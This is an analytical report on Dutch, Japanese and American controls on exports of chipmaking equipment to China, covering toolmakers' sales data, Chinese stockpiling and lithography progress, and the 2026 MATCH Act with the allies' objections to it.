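By April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to make companies stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls began. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, visited to argue for this, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

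In late August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts expire at the end of the year. The licences were thought to cover its best immersion machines. *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) says the United States had reportedly threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not stop such servicing. Prime Minister Dick Schoof said he would weigh ASML's interests against the American request. About a week later, the foreign ministry indicated it planned no further restrictions on servicing.

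The Dutch government does not discuss individual licences, so some may have lapsed. But it imposed no general ban, and ASML was still servicing machines in China in December 2025, according to CNAS. The US Bureau of Industry and Security was then preparing tougher rules on servicing that was still permitted, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fudzilla. The trade truce between the Trump administration and China had left the future of those rules unclear.

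### What the largest toolmakers sold to China

The most detailed figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report published in October 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Over eleven months, the committee had collected sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80–85% of the world market.

The committee relied on the companies' own figures and combined financial years that end in different months. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It called a buyer "restricted" if the buyer or a known parent or affiliate was on any of three American lists, covering exports, investment and links to the Chinese military. A sale to a restricted buyer was therefore not necessarily illegal, even for an American firm.

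The five companies sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the sales to China.

From 2022 to 2024, American firms' sales to buyers that were already restricted at the time fell, while allied firms' sales to them rose. The three American companies sold these buyers $786 million of equipment in 2024, 56% less than in 2022. A footnote in the same report instead gives a 16% increase in American sales, which does not fit the main figures. In 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, together more than three times the two firms' 2022 total.

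These figures are weaker evidence of backfilling than they look. ASML's main product is lithography machines, which no American firm makes, so most of its sales cannot have replaced American ones. Tokyo Electron competes with American firms, whose sales to restricted buyers fell by about $1 billion. It could have picked up much of that business, but the committee did not trace individual orders from one supplier to another. The American lists also grew during the period. The United States added Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory, to the export list only in December 2022, so the company's earlier purchases do not count as sales to a restricted buyer.

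The gap also disappears if the count includes every buyer restricted by February 2025. Those buyers provided 20% of 2024 revenue for Lam and KLA together and 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron together. Lam's sales to buyers already on the lists fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to firms the United States listed later rose by about $2 billion.

Five restricted firms were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers: SMIC, Yangtze Memory, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. The committee linked the last three to a network of factories that Huawei directs. The United States did not list these three firms until December 2024, so for most of the period American firms could sell them many machines without a licence.

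The United States also approved many sales to SMIC after listing it in 2020. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau approved 110 and refused 22. The committee thought these licences very likely did not cover advanced equipment.

### Buying ahead of the rules

China's share of ASML's lithography sales rose every year while the controls were tightening. The committee calculated these shares from the number of machines sold:

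| China's share of ASML's machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024 because the expensive EUV machines all went elsewhere. Its share of Tokyo Electron's revenue was 44%, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). For 2025, 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 33%, while CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts it at 27%, possibly because one counts only machines and the other includes servicing. ASML expects about 20% for 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

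Chinese buyers responded to the rules. Between 2023 and 2024, their orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because the Dutch government had restricted those machines, while orders for the less advanced 1980i nearly tripled. China spent a record $26 billion on chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2024, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*.

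Stockpiling accounted for only part of the increase. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which let the companies ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. China was also building many factories for older chips. The fall expected in 2026 could result from customers having bought early, but also from the end of that backlog.

### Advanced chips from immersion machines

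SMIC used repeated patterning to make and sell 7-nanometre chips in 2022, before the Netherlands or Japan controlled exports of any immersion machine. The same method can make more advanced chips. With the value of K in the Dutch regulation, the best immersion machine prints lines about 36 nanometres wide in one exposure, which repeat every 72 nanometres if the gaps are equally wide. A factory can divide that spacing by four through extra deposition and etching, which gives about 18 nanometres in theory. The tightest wiring on TSMC's 5-nanometre chips repeats every 28 nanometres, so SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* argues that a factory could make it without EUV.

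Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips it produces work. ASML told the House committee that yields at 3 to 5 nanometres would probably be "economically unjustifiable". These costs matter less to a company with state support and no other supplier.

Fedasiuk and Torres also calculate what the 90 or so immersion machines bought in 2024 could produce. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, one machine could make 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 could make about 216 million. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 exposures, including repeats. The 90 machines could therefore process about 2 million wafers a year, or more if dry machines printed the coarser layers. This is an upper limit, since machines stop for maintenance and many of these went to factories for older chips.

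Actual production of AI chips has been far below such a ceiling. An American official estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, though SemiAnalysis estimated that it would make about 800,000 with the help of stocks from foreign suppliers. American companies expected to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. The House committee credited the three countries' controls with helping to limit China's advanced production. But a shortage of advanced memory chips was also holding Huawei back, so lithography was probably neither its only constraint nor its tightest.

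### China's own lithography machines

China depends on ASML because it has no good substitute. A 2015 government roadmap set targets of making immersion machines in China by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, and SMIC has been testing another from Yuliangsheng, a firm linked to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*.

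快科技 claimed in November 2026 that the Shanghai machine had entered volume production, but gave no source. Other estimates make that doubtful. CSIS estimates that domestic lithography meets about 1% of China's needs. In September 2026 the bank UBS expected China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, but not to match ASML's best machine this decade, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. China has also reportedly built an EUV prototype, which would not be commercially viable before 2030.

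Chinese toolmakers have done better at other steps. Their share of the Chinese equipment market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mostly outside lithography. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of CSIS warn that further controls would speed up this growth. Nie and her co-authors reply that China was already committed to replacing foreign equipment, as the 2015 roadmap suggests. Controls can still make Chinese chipmakers more willing to buy an inferior domestic machine, because they cannot be sure of getting a foreign one.

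### Why Chinese production kept advancing

China's progress is partly due to looser Dutch and Japanese rules, which let ASML and Tokyo Electron keep selling unlisted equipment to SMIC's advanced plants and let ASML keep servicing machines there. If the Netherlands and Japan had adopted the American end-user control in October 2022, much of the $4.2 billion in sales that the two firms made to restricted buyers in 2024 would have needed a licence. Some of those sales would probably have gone ahead anyway, since the Bureau granted many licences for SMIC.

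Earlier purchases explain another part. China's newest production lines use the 2050i and 2100i, according to Fudzilla, and ASML could still ship these models during 2023. Faster allied action would have kept some of these machines out of China. Fedasiuk and Torres blame a two-year delay in tightening Dutch controls, but the delay was that long only for the 1970i and 1980i. No later agreement could have removed the machines that SMIC used for its 7-nanometre chips in 2022.

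The thresholds explain the surge in 1980i sales better than any difference between the allies. If the Dutch had copied the American rule of 2023 exactly, ASML could still have sold the machine without a licence to factories that made only older chips. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, told a House hearing that Chinese buyers then stockpiled such machines or moved them to advanced production lines. The House committee wrote more cautiously that the buyers "could be diverting them".

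Only a countrywide control, like the Dutch one of September 2024, could have closed this route. Even that can still allow sales of less capable models. In an April 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained that ASML was selling China the NXT:1965i under looser rules than those for the 1980i, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*.

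## The bill to impose matching controls on allies, 2026

Moolenaar's complaint about the 1965i coincided with a bill that would let the United States control such machines itself. On 2 April 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, with Moolenaar as a cosponsor. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a companion bill on 13 April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Democrats cosponsored both bills.

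The bill sets allied governments a deadline for adopting controls equivalent to the American ones. If a government misses it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from that country. The department can already do this under the foreign direct product rule, but in 2024 it chose to exempt the Netherlands and Japan, a choice the bill would take away.

### The House committee's text, step by step

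The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. Baumgartner had already rewritten it as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

Under this version, the Commerce and State Departments have 90 days after the bill becomes law to list "key chokepoint" equipment and the most important Chinese factories. Equipment qualifies if no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's, whatever the equipment is used for. Because China is behind in nearly all lithography, the agencies could list dry machines as well as immersion ones if they also find that national security warrants the control.

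The bill's list includes some equipment from the start, including everything in two broad American control categories. The bill also adds an American entry for lithography machines, but removes one of its conditions. That condition appears to be the overlay limit. If so, the list covers every immersion machine, including the 1965i.

The key factories are plants in China that make advanced chips, Chinese toolmakers' plants, and the restricted plants of SMIC, Yangtze Memory and the memory maker CXMT. The bill exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run.

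Talks with allies begin as soon as the bill becomes law. American officials must ask each supplier country for two kinds of control:

- a countrywide control on chokepoint equipment, with a presumption of denial for sales and a licence requirement for servicing;
- an end-user control on everything sent to a key factory, also with a presumption of denial, and a licence requirement for servicing there.

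An ally may use other rules if they have "the same practical effect". The Netherlands could therefore keep its product lists and add dry lithography machines to them, then refuse licences for SMIC's advanced plants and grant licences for other buyers.

After 240 days, the agencies must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has complied or list those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The definition of a supplier country covers countries that make chokepoint components, so it could include Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's lenses.

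If any ally has not complied, the Commerce Department must impose both kinds of control on equipment exported from the countries on the list and require a licence for servicing at key factories. As written, the servicing requirement is not limited to the listed countries, so if the Netherlands alone failed to comply, Japanese engineers could need an American licence as well as Dutch ones.

The bill would give the department several ways to claim jurisdiction. The most important is a de minimis threshold of zero, which would remove the obstacle that the first Trump administration faced over the EUV sale. The department could claim jurisdiction over a machine that contained one controlled American part, or one chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment, and almost all modern machines contain at least one of these. The department could also restrict the American components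 that foreign toolmakers buy.

To cover servicing, the bill cites General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule against dealing with an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. The rule covers servicing as well as selling or moving an item, so it could apply to work that the foreign direct product rule does not clearly cover. The department would write to the chief executives of the affected foreign companies to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

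Once an ally has adopted all the required controls, the agencies may lift the American controls on its exports. The agencies must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own controls, including through its "licensing administration policies or practices". To apply that clause, American officials would have to judge how Dutch officials decide individual cases, which the Dutch government has refused to discuss even with its own parliament. The law would expire after five years.

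### What changed between versions

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list equipment and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for listed equipment | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
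| Servicing at key factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy of denial |
| Chinese firms named | 15 | 5 | None |

The first House bill was the harshest. It named five chipmakers (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and two memory makers) and ten toolmakers, and it covered any factory that one of the main firms had ever owned or controlled. The committee's text identifies SMIC and the memory makers only by citing an earlier law. It drops Huawei and Hua Hong from the definition, though their plants still count if they make advanced chips.

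The Senate bill puts more weight on diplomacy. It says an agreement with "positive incentives" is the most sustainable way to align controls. Before acting against a country, the agencies must certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would harm national security. They judge each ally separately, and the servicing rule applies only to countries that have not complied. But the bill makes it hard to remove equipment from the list, because a Chinese machine counts as comparable only if chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

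In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the 240-day text to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This draft required the agencies to consult allies during the review and let them report confidentially to Congress on allied compliance. An ally could then have satisfied Washington by refusing licences without announcing it, much as the three governments kept the text of their 2023 understanding secret.

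### The bill's position in early December

As of 5 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Its supporters had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The Senate's version of the defence bill became the main means of passing the MATCH Act. A package of amendments to that version would include the act and two bills on AI chips, according to a news report of 15 July republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups asked House leaders in August to keep all three bills in the final law. The request suggests that the House version did not contain them. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions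 in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first signal of support. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) lists the MATCH Act as one of the three and reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The other two would bar sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months and require exporters to track chips abroad.

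The version under discussion appears to be a compromise. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days, as in the April bills, and that negotiators had softened the servicing rule so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, as in the House committee's text, instead of being banned from doing so. Bloomberg expected the full defence package within days, so the wording could still change.

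If the president signed the bill at the end of December, a 150-day deadline would fall in late May 2027 and a 240-day deadline in late August. The difference matters because governments need time to write regulations. After the January 2023 talks, Japan's rules took 177 days to come into force and the Dutch rules took 217. Although both countries had already agreed to act, they would have missed a 150-day deadline and met a 240-day one.

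### The case for compulsion

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says that American firms face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and that China uses front companies to evade controls on named buyers. The group wants countrywide controls because using a front company gains nothing if every buyer in China faces the same restriction.

The front-company argument is stronger than the unequal-treatment argument, and the surge in Chinese orders for the 1980i supports it. Unequal treatment is harder to show from sales, because the gap between allied and American firms depends on which buyers count as restricted. But the laws do differ, since the Dutch have no end-user control like the American one.

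Supporters also want to force a decision. The Netherlands took ten months to list the 1980i after the United States had done so, and Washington failed to secure a general ban on servicing in 2024. But the United States is partly responsible for the delay since then. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the Trump administration had made no substantive update to its chip and equipment controls since December 2024 and had considered loosening some. Congress is therefore pressing the administration as well as the allies. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a senior European official as saying that when the EU raised the bill with the White House, it was told only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

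Supporters of the bill can cite the 1980i as a precedent, since the Dutch government put the machine on its own control list to take back licensing from Washington. The bill would offer allies a similar trade on a much larger scale, but they would have to adopt a presumption of denial, which the Dutch did not have to do for the 1980i.

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, which added to the pressure. ASML denied shipping one, though that does not strictly rule out a resale by another owner. But an EUV machine is enormous and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so a secret transfer would have been difficult. Even if a machine had reached China, that would be weak evidence that the bill was needed, because the Netherlands already refuses to license EUV sales to China and the remedy would be better enforcement.

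### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to American jurisdiction over Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had already gone to Washington in June to discuss the bill. It was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and he seemed mainly irritated afterwards, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026).

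Opposition grew as the vote approached. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" while visiting President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December, Jetten announced a direct appeal to American lawmakers (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

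The European Union has taken the same side. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should settle export controls through consultation, rather than one ally imposing them on the rest, 葉 reports. The best immersion machines have been on the common European control list since November 2025, so the dispute now also directly concerns EU law.

How much ASML would lose depends on how broadly the agencies define chokepoint equipment. JPMorgan estimated that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. Up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If China's share of revenue in 2028 is still near the 20% that ASML expects for 2026, JPMorgan's estimate implies that ASML would lose roughly half its Chinese sales.

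Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned in October that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. The bill is meant to counter this by treating Chinese toolmakers' plants as key factories, which would cut them off from American and allied components. That could slow the rivals, but it would also give them more reason to replace foreign parts.

Japan faces the same deadline, but more of its companies would have to comply, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Japan already reviews each sale of listed equipment to China, so it could meet some of the bill's requirements by refusing more licences, without changing its list. It would need a new rule for unlisted equipment bound for advanced Chinese factories.

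Benson and Linafelter of CSIS raise two practical objections. The first is that restricting equipment for CXMT and Yangtze Memory, the bill's targets, would limit how much memory they could add to the world market. The second is that the US export control agency has lost staff. The bill would require the agency to complete a worldwide review in two or three months, then process licence applications from foreign companies it has never had to supervise on this scale. If staff shortages delayed servicing licences for months, the licence requirement could become a ban in practice, because chipmakers cannot leave stopped machines idle that long.

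They also argue that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control items outside the Wassenaar list, but both did so in 2023 through their national lists. The objection is stronger against the end-user control, because the Dutch regulation covers only listed products. But the bill's "same practical effect" clause would let the Dutch government extend its product list instead.

### Chinese pressure on the allies

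Allied governments also have to consider how China would respond. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first equipment controls, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. China produces most of the world's supply of both. The requirement applied to exports to all countries, so it put pressure on the United States and its allies together.

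In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals needed for car production. New equipment controls could therefore hurt Japan's car industry, which is much larger than its chipmaking equipment industry.

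The Netherlands had a similar experience in 2025 with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. On 30 September, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over the company's major decisions, citing fears that its technology and production could move abroad. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers depended on them, and some soon cut production. China then began allowing exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

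That dispute was over control of a company, not the sale of equipment, but it showed that China could disrupt European factories within weeks using ordinary chips that no export control agency treats as advanced. The MATCH Act would have allied governments accept this kind of risk. The House text leaves the "additional incentives" they might receive in return to a report due 120 days after the bill becomes law.
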